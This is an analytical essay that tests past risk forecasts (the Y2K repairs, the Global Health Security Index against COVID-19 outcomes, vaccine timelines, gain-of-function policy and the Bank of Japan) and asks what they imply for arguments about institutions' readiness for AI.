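Some forecasters expected computer failures to cause severe economic damage, and a few expected the end of civilisation. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) cites the economist Ed Yardeni's 1997 testimony to a Senate committee as an example of the economic forecast. Others avoided committing themselves. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the special committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, a range that covered almost any outcome (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*).

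The special committee also doubted that institutions would cope. With ten months to go, its members complained that leadership was lacking at the highest levels, that company boards saw the problem as purely technical, and that national emergency planning had only just begun.

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem from roughly 1995 to 1999. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the higher figure came from a magazine journalist.

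The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. A satellite intelligence system at the Defense Department failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, made $50 million in payments one day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The worst reported faults were abroad. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and a fault at a nuclear plant in Ukraine cut power generation by 45%. The committee considered its sources reliable, but it could not verify every report or establish that the date fault caused every failure. Some errors came from the repairs. A telephone company in Milwaukee updated its software to prepare for 2000, and the new version filled the directory's government listings with mistakes.

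The committee concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary, while Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted. Both sides accept that almost nothing serious happened, but disagree about what would have happened without the repairs.

### A forecast that defeats itself, in numbers

Just after the new year, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, repeated that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had already done. People did a great deal more, so nobody can score that conditional forecast.

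Suppose an engineer puts the chance of disaster at 90% if nobody repairs the computers and 5% if people do. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that people will repair them. Her overall forecast should then be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 22%.

If she goes on television and says "90%", she is right about what would happen without repairs and badly wrong about what will happen. Assuming all her beliefs are correct, her expected Brier penalty is about 0.63 for announcing 90% and 0.17 for announcing 22%. Out of a hundred such warnings, people would ignore about 20, and 18 of those would end in disaster, matching her 90%. They would heed the other 80, and four of those would end in disaster anyway. A critic who counted all hundred would find 22 disasters where she had seemed to predict 90.

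Her warning may also be why people made the repairs. If it raised the chance of repair from 20% to 80%, it cut the overall risk from 73% to 22%. The more people she persuades, the worse her forecast of 90% will look afterwards.

She could give both numbers, "90% if we do nothing, and 22% as things stand", but the second may weaken the first. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same temptation among climate scientists, who tend to be more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. They fear that a forecast that accounts for society's response will reduce the worry that drives that response.

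Now compare her with a sceptic who thinks the fault is nearly harmless.

| | Risk without repair | Risk with repair | Overall risk, if repair has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A quiet New Year's Day had a probability of 0.95 under the sceptic's view and 0.78 under the engineer's, so it favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. That advantage disappears once we know the repairs were made, because the sceptic and the engineer both gave a repaired country a 95% chance of a quiet day. The quiet day in the United States is therefore almost no evidence of who was right. In a country that made no repairs, a quiet day would favour the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.10, a ratio of 9.5.

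### The countries and firms that did little

Quiggin's main evidence comes from places that made few repairs. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Quiggin says much of eastern Europe and the developing world ignored the problem almost entirely. On 8 November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate all but essential staff from some embassies, but neither the travel warning nor the evacuations turned out to be necessary.

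Small firms in the United States provide a second comparison. Surveys had suggested that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were not ready, yet few reported failures in January. Koskinen's council explained that firms usually fix such faults quickly and tell nobody. Quiggin replied that this amounts to endorsing "fix on failure", the ordinary practice of repairing a program only after it breaks. He thought that large firms and government agencies could have done the same for most of their systems, with thorough repairs only for the few that must never stop.

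These comparisons are the nearest thing the episode has to a control group. Every country faced the same fault on the same date, and the people who feared disaster had named the unprepared countries in advance. So when Italy came through safely, they could not easily say they had always considered it well prepared.

But nobody assigned countries to the two groups at random, and repairs in one country could protect another. If an American company corrected a program it also sold in Italy, its Italian customers received the correction too. The Senate committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It thought that multinational companies had repaired more of their foreign sites than outsiders realised, and that late starters had learned quickly from those that started earlier. More than 170 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on the problem in June 1999, and by the committee's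 account nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort. Some countries simply set their computers' clocks back.

Quiggin gave two replies to this "piggyback" argument. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that had to be checked one by one, information from America could not have saved Italy much of the work. And if copying the Americans was enough, Australia should have done that instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. The second point holds for Australia but not for the whole world, because somebody had to make the repairs that the others copied.

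Another objection is that Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin called this absurd for a rich country but accepted that it might be true of very poor ones. He added that, on the standard account, countries relying on old mainframes should have suffered most. The committee's members answered only that American systems were more numerous and more closely connected. They admitted that they had known little about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone networks.

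The comparison also does not cleanly separate countries that repaired their systems from countries that did not. Quiggin himself writes that Italy worked on its critical systems, though most campaigners thought the work inadequate. He also claims that only English-speaking countries made a large effort, but some analysts whom the committee cites thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

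The strength of the evidence from Italy depends heavily on how well we think the country prepared. If we are sure that Italy repaired nothing that mattered, its safe passage favours the sceptic over the engineer by 9.5 to 1. If there was an even chance that the Italians had quietly fixed enough, the probability of a quiet night on the engineer's view was about 0.53, and the ratio drops to 1.8. Adding more countries helps less than it would if their outcomes were independent, since the same corrected software may have protected all of them.

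Another weakness is incomplete reporting. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in many of them. Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. This objection applies more to small failures, such as a faulty payroll, than to disasters such as a national blackout, which people could hardly hide.

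The committee's list suggests that repairs prevented some small failures. It includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had run a large campaign. The two figures cover different kinds of firm and the committee had not verified them, so the gap may mean little. If it is real, British firms avoided many minor problems that French firms experienced and survived.

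Embedded chips are better evidence for Quiggin than Italy is. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Across 50 billion chips, that reduced the expected failures from at least a billion to about half a million. The most frightening part of the forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000, and some people knew this before the new year. Repairs can hardly explain so large an error, since the tests were meant to find out how chips would behave when the date changed.

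The evidence supports a modest version of Quiggin's view. Governments and large companies probably repaired much more than they needed to, but no country's experience shows what would have happened if everyone had left the critical systems alone. Some of the extra spending was also not wasted, because it bought equipment that firms would have needed within a few years anyway.

If Quiggin is right, institutions failed by overspending, which pessimists seldom predict. He attributed the overspending to officials' incentive to avoid blame. An official who recommended "fix on failure" would gain little if it worked and might face a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs for whatever went well. Some officials stayed calm. The Australian Treasury advised at the time that the greatest immediate threat seemed to be a loss of business and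 consumer confidence, as The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* later reported.

Neither Australia nor the United States seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looked back after 25 years and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. He had written in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble, so he too was defending an earlier forecast, though he had made it before the date.

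### How often are warnings false?

When people asked whether the repairs had been worth the money, the most common answer was that it was better to be safe. *A precautionary tale* (2002) treats this as an unexpected case of the "precautionary principle", the idea that we should act against a possible danger before science has established how large it is. Critics of the principle say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. To judge whether they are right, we would need to know how often warnings turn out to be false.

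Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a handful of authors who thought false alarms were common.

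They then applied a definition from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's 2007 article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. The 88 cases divide as follows.

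| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Regulation would have exchanged one risk for another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the labelling of saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, American reluctance to permit food irradiation, extra planting in 1971 against a maize disease, and the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everybody against swine flu. The swine flu campaign has a better control group than Y2K, because doctors had vaccinated only about 40 million of 200 million Americans when the government suspended it, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Although the forecast failed, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew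 in 1976.

Four out of 88 is under 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their count does not support this, partly because their definition excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim was false by any ordinary standard, but they leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. If we set aside the disputed cases and count only the 4 false positives and the 28 real risks, one in eight was false. If we add all 11 unregulated alarms to the false ones, which is surely too many, the share rises to 15 in 43, or about a third.

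The standard of proof also favours warnings, because scientists can seldom show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Many false alarms will therefore remain "uncertain" for decades. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected that the original study used "questionable criteria" to label highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

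The sample would be biased however its cases were categorized. Hansen and Tickner began with warnings that critics had attacked, so they measured how often those critics were right. Suppose there were 1,000 warnings over the period. The 88 on the list contain four confirmed false alarms, but the other 912 might contain none or several hundred, since few people write books about forgotten scares. The list also omits warnings so plainly correct that no critic disputed them. The agency's first volume had the opposite bias, because its editors chose cases in which governments had ignored a warning and people had suffered. They invited industry representatives to submit false alarms but received no suitable ones. Comparing the two volumes therefore cannot show whether false alarms or ignored warnings are more common.

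Famous warnings, like the ones Schubert chose, are no better as a sample, because we forget dangers that were quickly fixed after someone reported them. The Senate committee's 35 hearings are a fairer sample, because the committee chose their subjects before anyone knew the outcomes. In the titles, the committee asked questions such as whether the cupboards would be bare and whether petrol queues would return, and the answer was nearly always no. But the hearings are closer to one test than to 35, because they all concerned the same fault and the same repair effort.

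Y2K is not among the 88 cases, which cover only health and the environment. It probably would not have counted as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's rule anyway, because the fault was real and the size of the danger is still disputed.

### The Year 2000 problem as an argument about AI

An optimist about AI can present Y2K as a case in which governments and companies heard a technical warning, believed it and fixed the fault in time. A pessimist about institutions can use Quiggin's account, in which the authorities misjudged a risk, spent heavily on it and never checked whether they had been right. People who think the warnings about AI are exaggerated can use the same account to argue that experts sometimes frighten one another. Each argument assumes an answer to whether the Y2K threat justified the spending, which remains an open question.

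It is also easy to become a sceptic afterwards. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalled that people who doubted global warming had mostly gone along with the Y2K preparations. By 15 January 2000 the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, was citing Y2K as an example of needless alarm, and it was still doing so nine years later. Quiggin said he was open to correction, but he had not noticed any of these doubters supporting "fix on failure" while it was still unpopular.

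Whichever reading is right, institutions did prepare for the year 2000. That is some evidence against the view that they ignore every technical danger, but Y2K was unusually easy to act on. It had a fixed date, a cause that non-experts could understand and a complete, if expensive, repair. People who warn about AI disagree about when the danger will arrive and what form it will take, and nobody has a repair that is known to work. The incentives may also differ, because a bank that spent too much on fixing its date fields lost some money, while an AI company that holds back a product may lose its customers to a rival.

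## Rankings of pandemic preparedness tested by COVID-19

Italy's quiet New Year was hard to interpret because how well it had prepared for the Year 2000 was partly a matter of opinion. For pandemics, researchers had assessed each country's preparations in advance. In October 2019, weeks before the first cases of COVID-19 were identified, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. By mid-May 2020, both had more reported COVID-19 deaths per head than most other rich countries.

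### What the index measured

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the index scored countries from 0 to 100. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries devised a framework of 85 sub-indicators in six categories: preventing the emergence or release of pathogens, detecting and reporting outbreaks early, responding rapidly, treating the sick and protecting health workers, complying with international norms, and the country's general vulnerability. The scores relied entirely on published information, and the panel did not question the officials who would have to run an emergency response.

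The United States scored 83.5 and ranked first in four categories, with 98.2 for early detection and reporting. The United Kingdom scored 77.9 and ranked first for rapid response. The average country scored about 40, and no country was fully prepared, according to the index.

The index can be read as a comparative forecast that if two countries face the same virus, the one with the higher score should suffer less. It is an inventory of laws, laboratories and plans, which is useful only if countries that have more of these things do better in an outbreak. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* treats the index as a measure of this expectation. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the index, however, because it gives no probabilities and names no outcome.

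The forecast is also conditional, because a government may have laboratories and plans but fail to use them. In April 2020 the index's website published an article whose title said the United States led the world "by GHS Index Score, not by Response". The distinction is reasonable, but it resembles the excuses of Tetlock's experts. If the score applies only when leaders act well, it leaves out much of what people wanted to predict.

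### A first test in 36 countries

Abbey and colleagues tested the index on 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using figures for 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on reported cases per million people, reported deaths per million, tests per thousand, and recoveries as a share of cases. Then they averaged the four ranks and compared the result with the index.

The rank correlation was −0.41, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Countries that the index rated as better prepared therefore tended to do worse.

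| Country | Index score | Index rank (of 195) | Performance rank (of 36) | Reported deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 1 | 32 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 2 | 35 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 | 3 | 36 | 326 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 47.9 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| Luxembourg | 43.8 | 67 | 15 | 165 |

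Some of the measures were poor. In the data, Britain had a recovery rate of 0.45% and New Zealand had one of 124%. The first figure must mean that Britain was hardly recording recoveries, and the second is impossible. Abbey and colleagues admit that the recovery rate has limited use, yet it counts for a quarter of the final rank. Reported cases are little better, because a country finds more cases when it tests more people. Iceland had tested the most people per head and had the second-highest case rate, while Japan had tested fewer than two people per thousand and had the lowest case rate.

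Deaths are less likely to go uncounted, and on deaths per million alone the United States still ranked 29th of the 36 countries and the United Kingdom 33rd. The poor results of the two countries ranked highest for preparedness therefore do not depend on the weaker measures.

Other early studies agreed. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with countries' scores on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment that the World Health Organization runs. Higher scores on both were weakly correlated with more deaths, not fewer (0.31 and 0.37). The two measures agreed closely with each other, so the problem was not limited to one panel of experts.

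### Why the outcome measure changes the verdict

These studies used government-reported deaths, and a government well prepared for a pandemic will probably also count deaths more completely. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich, and rich countries have a larger share of old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. Both facts make a well-prepared country look worse than it is.

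Two imaginary countries show the effect. In the high-scoring country, 20% of people are over 65, the virus kills 3,600 per million of them and 100 per million of everyone else, and doctors record 95% of the deaths. In the low-scoring country, 5% of people are over 65, the virus kills 6,000 per million of them and 200 per million of everyone else, and doctors record 40% of the deaths.

| Deaths per million people | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
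|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 760 | 196 |
| All deaths from the virus | 800 | 490 |
| All deaths, if 10% of people in each country were over 65 | 450 | 780 |

People in the high-scoring country were less likely to die of COVID-19 at every age, but its reported death rate is almost four times the other country's. Correcting for unreported deaths narrows the gap, and giving both countries the same age structure reverses it.

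Researchers can estimate the deaths missing from official counts using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* divides excess deaths by reported COVID-19 deaths to get an "undercount ratio". Using excess deaths instead of reported deaths can change how countries compare. The United States and Brazil reported very high death tolls, but *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* cites estimates by *The Economist* in which Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India all had more excess deaths per head than either. New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year.

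Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections in BMJ Global Health in 2023 and found that a higher index score predicted lower mortality. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 analysis, shows the effect of each correction. It compares countries of similar income and estimates the ratio by which the death rate, 300 days after a country's first reported case, changes with each 10% on the index. A ratio below 1 means that better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

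| Outcome | Death-rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missed deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missed deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The direction of the estimate changes, but the three intervals overlap heavily, and even the last one reaches 1.00, which means no effect. If the 10% means ten points on the 100-point scale, a lead of 40 points, about the gap between the United States and Luxembourg, would be associated with a death rate roughly a third lower, though the data are also compatible with no difference.

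The results also depend on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates over time in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55). One likely reason is that the virus reached well-connected countries first, so the early counts partly reflected how many travellers a country received. Vaccination, which began in December 2020, may also have helped high-scoring countries later. Abbey and colleagues took their figures in May 2020, close to when the index looked worst.

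Age may matter less than the imaginary example suggests, at least among countries with good records. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) adjusted selected countries' excess deaths for age and found that their ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between the crude and adjusted lists. Richer countries also had lower age-adjusted excess mortality, with a rank correlation of −0.69. National income is therefore a natural baseline for the index, since it is easy to look up, whereas the index relied on 21 experts. The 2024 analysis suggests that the index adds some information beyond income, but perhaps not much.

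The index seems to have been a weak but useful guide across the world as a whole, and a bad guide to the countries it ranked highest. Both can be true because a modest overall correlation allows for some very large errors. The index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but they were not the countries that suffered least on any of these measures.

The favourable results deserve some caution because nobody had committed to a measure before the pandemic, and researchers proposed the corrections after the index had done poorly on simpler tests. Each correction is sensible, and most epidemiologists would have asked for them in advance, but critics and defenders can still choose the outcome, date and set of countries that suit them. If the index's makers had written in 2019 that they expected high-scoring countries to have lower age-adjusted excess mortality after two years,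 critics and defenders would have much less to argue about.

### When would a vaccine arrive?

Institutions did better at developing COVID-19 vaccines than many people expected. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop, and even the hurried first Ebola vaccine took five. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus specialists in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine would probably be available within 18 months, which the study called "very optimistic". *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) gave experts' estimate for a hurried vaccine as 12 to 18 months.

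China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, according to *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*. Twelve to 18 months from that date would have been January to July 2021. *Pandemic preparedness and response* reports that the first vaccines were approved within 326 days of the sequencing. Day 326 was 2 December 2020, when Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The United States followed on 11 December, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*.

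The experts were therefore right that a vaccine would take less than 18 months, and those who said at least 12 months slightly overestimated the time. However, the survey asked when a vaccine would be "available", and most Americans could not get a dose until the spring of 2021. By that criterion, an estimate of 12 to 18 months was about right.

The specialists clearly beat the baseline. If a specialist meant 75% by "likely" and someone relying on the history of vaccines gave 5%, their Brier scores would be 0.06 and 0.90, and the likelihood ratio would be 15 to 1 in the specialist's favor. This is only one event, but researchers recorded the forecasts in advance, from a large group they had not picked for being right.

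The same specialists did less well on treatments. They favoured remdesivir and antibodies from recovered patients, and did not expect steroids such as dexamethasone to matter much. A British trial reported in June 2020 that dexamethasone saved lives among severely ill patients. The specialists did better on vaccines. The two candidates they thought most promising, from Oxford University and the American company Moderna, both went into wide use.

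Britain came second from last in the ranking by Abbey and colleagues, yet its scientists developed one of the main vaccines and ran the trial that found an effective treatment, and its regulator authorised a vaccine before the American regulator did. The United States had one of the highest death rates in the OECD but also produced vaccines in record time. No single level of "government competence" fits either country's record. Differences between the tasks may explain why. A few expert organisations could develop a vaccine, and they had a precise goal and stood to profit from success. To contain the virus, politicians had to impose burdens on millions of people before most of them were convinced of the danger.

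The speed of the vaccine was partly due to technology rather than institutions, although regulators around the world also changed how they ran clinical trials. *Pandemic preparedness and response* credits the vaccines with saving over 14 million lives in their first year, but it also says that millions died before they arrived. It cites a model in which the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years is 27.5%, falling to 8.1% if effective vaccines are ready within 100 days of a new pathogen's discovery. The COVID-19 vaccine effort was a great success by past standards, but at 326 days it took more than three times as long as that 100-day target.

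### Krakovna's lessons for a gradual arrival of AI

Many people who worry about AI hope that it will develop gradually, in a "slow takeoff" that gives society time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Early in the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that COVID-19 had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. She wrote that countries had learned from SARS but failed to adapt the lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

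Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve, though she called her argument fairly speculative. She told a reader that the pandemic response had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutions, and had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

One of Krakovna's readers objected that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would be in use throughout the economy long before it became dangerous. Others replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings of a pandemic. Krakovna answered that governments' reactions in 2020 are evidence about an AI crisis that unfolds over months, while their lack of preparation before 2020 is evidence about one that unfolds over years.

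Another reader pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions stretch over several years. He had also argued that the pandemic raised many new problems, but he withdrew part of this after someone reminded him that countries had failed at problems they already understood. His point about timing seems right, but it doesn't explain the empty stockpiles, which governments had years to fill.

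The strongest objection to Krakovna's argument is that her examples leave out vaccine development, the task institutions handled best, because she wrote before a vaccine existed. This omission matters if a handful of expert companies can make AI safe once they take the problem seriously, as they did with the vaccine. It matters less if safety requires governments to impose large burdens before most people see the danger, since the empty stockpiles are then the closer comparison.

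In a later review of her post, Krakovna stood by the analogy and added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", though they knew that early lockdowns worked better. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to those they have already faced.

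### The gain-of-function argument

A more pessimistic argument rests on the fact that governments did not ban "gain-of-function" research after 2020. In this research, scientists alter a virus to make it more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn which natural strains to fear. Two groups published such work on bird flu in 2012. An accident in a laboratory doing this research could start a pandemic, and some people suspect that one started COVID-19, so one might have expected sensible governments to ban it.

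Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent pessimist about AI, used this point in a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. MIRI summarises his view as a prediction that governments will not prepare for AI, coordinate over it or deal with it competently. His main evidence was COVID-19. He cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had stopped American hospitals from using their own tests for the virus while the official tests were giving bad results. The best rule he could find for predicting governments was that they would do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way".

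Ngo answered that one could instead conclude that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He offered this to show that Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest reading, not as his own forecast. Yudkowsky called the alternative "absurdly optimistic" and replied that such governments would have agreed to ban gain-of-function research worldwide.

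When Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them. He had expected the virus to spread through everybody. He made the kind of error Schubert described by expecting governments to do much less than they did. Yudkowsky's rule would not have helped him avoid this error, because "the wrong thing" could mean a lockdown or the lack of one. His FDA example is also selective, as the agency authorised a vaccine in December of the same year.

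Nate Soares, also of MIRI, set out the argument more fully in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). A "warning shot" is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but not to cause a catastrophe, and many people hope that one would prompt governments to act. Soares replied that the pandemic had been a warning shot for biology, with a death toll in the tens of millions. Gain-of-function research had little money behind it and was supported by just a few researchers who thought it was "cool and might be helpful". He argued that if governments could not ban this research, they will not manage to ban AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and for which the case for expecting a catastrophe is harder to follow.

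This reasoning assumes that a government which fails at an easy task will also fail at harder ones. Readers disputed this with examples of governments acting on dangers, including the Year 2000 computer repairs, the tracking of asteroids and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning a few experiments, and governments partly managed it. In another session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested why results vary. He said the treaty against biological weapons had no verification system because the great powers did not care much about those weapons, whereas verification worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. If Shulman is right, we can infer little from how governments treated an obscure branch of virology about how they would treat a technology that the great powers care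 about strongly.

A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any governments have managed before, so a plan that relies on governments needs some sign that they can do better than they have in the past. This is a fair demand, but it now depends on how hard AI is, and the failure to ban gain-of-function research adds little support for it.

The pandemic was also an unclear warning about laboratories, because nobody has established where the virus came from. Officials who believe it came from animals have no reason to draw a lesson about laboratory experiments. Funding for pandemic preparedness is a stronger example for Soares, because everyone agrees that pandemics happen. The Biden administration proposed $30 billion, but Congress dropped it from the bill, though it approved smaller amounts elsewhere.

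Even without these objections, the absence of a ban would be weak evidence. If a pessimist had given a worldwide ban by 2022 a 5% chance and an optimist 20%, its absence would favour the pessimist by 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Much stronger evidence would require optimists who had confidently predicted a ban, and Soares names none.

The United States suspended funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox in federal laboratories. Those accidents were a much smaller warning than the pandemic, but they did change policy temporarily. In 2022, one of Soares's readers asked him whether new restrictions within a year would alter his estimate of how much a warning shot would help. No new restrictions came within that year. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research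 until officials had written a new policy. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes the field as "broadly defunded" since the pandemic but still legal, with little oversight of private laboratories.

If Soares meant that governments would never act, he was therefore too pessimistic, but he was roughly right if he meant that they would not act promptly or together. For AI, the delay may matter most. A restriction adopted five years after the first serious accident would be useful if dangerous systems take decades to develop, but could come too late if they take two or three years.

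## The Bank of Japan and the claim that an outsider can see an institution fail

Yudkowsky had argued for distrusting institutions well before the pandemic, and his main example then was the Bank of Japan. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky 2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he claimed that the bank had created too little money for years and that this had cost Japan trillions of dollars. He said he could tell this from reading economics blogs, with little background in the subject. Japan changed its policy in 2013, and he took the growth that followed as proof that he had been right.

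### Why an amateur might know better

Yudkowsky once called Japan's monetary policy "utterly deranged" in a footnote, and a friend asked how he could know that. Japan's slump might have had other causes, such as its ageing population, low employment among women or heavy regulation.

Yudkowsky answered with an argument about incentives. Hardly anyone can predict the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of people would get rich by spotting a mistake in it, and their trades would correct the mistake. Nobody gets rich by spotting a mistake at the Bank of Japan, because share prices already reflect the bad policy, only the Bank controls the money supply, and its governors get no bonus when the economy grows. An error can therefore last for years even if many people know about it. Yudkowsky concluded that he shouldn't be very surprised to find the Bank either competent or incompetent, so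 he could trust a blogger's argument against it if the argument seemed sound. The blogger he trusted most was the economist Scott Sumner.

The incentives explain how the Bank could have gone wrong without anyone correcting it. Whether it did go wrong is a question for economics.

### How too little money can shrink an economy

Nominal GDP is the value of everything a country produces, at current prices. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices, so it measures how much the country produces. If nominal GDP rises by 1% in a year when prices fall by 1%, real GDP rises by about 2%.

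When a central bank creates too little money, people spend less and nominal GDP is lower. Real GDP may be lower too, because wages are slow to fall. Suppose a factory takes in 100 million yen a month and pays 70 million in wages. Spending drops across the country, and the factory now takes in 97 million. If its workers and suppliers accepted 3% less, it would employ as many people and make as much as before. But workers resist pay cuts (economists call their wages "sticky"), so the factory still pays them 70 million and has 27 million left for everything else instead of 30 million. It will probably hire fewer people and make less. Creating more money reverses this until wages catch up. After that, prices are higher and output is what it would have been anyway.

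Central banks usually encourage spending by cutting interest rates, but Japan had no room left to cut (Chuo University, 2026). Even on an interest-free loan, a borrower repays money worth 1% more after a year if prices fall by 1%, but about 2% less if they rise by 2%. Critics such as Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke therefore wanted the Bank to promise inflation and to create enough money to make people believe the promise.

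Shinzo Abe campaigned on this idea and became prime minister in December 2012. He threatened to change the law that made the Bank independent (*Abenomics*, Hausman and Wieland 2014). In January 2013 the Bank adopted a 2% inflation target. In April its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to reach the target within two years by doubling the monetary base, which is cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank.

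### Barnett's check against the official figures

Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP grew by 2.3% immediately after the change, whereas "the previous trend was for falling RGDP". In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared this with official data and found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation stayed below the target until 2022, apart from a jump in April 2014 caused by a rise in the consumption tax.

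A footnote in Yudkowsky's chapter cites an article about falling unemployment, but Barnett found it hard to see much effect there either. Unemployment had already fallen from a peak of 5.5% in the 2008–09 recession to an average of 4.0% in 2013.

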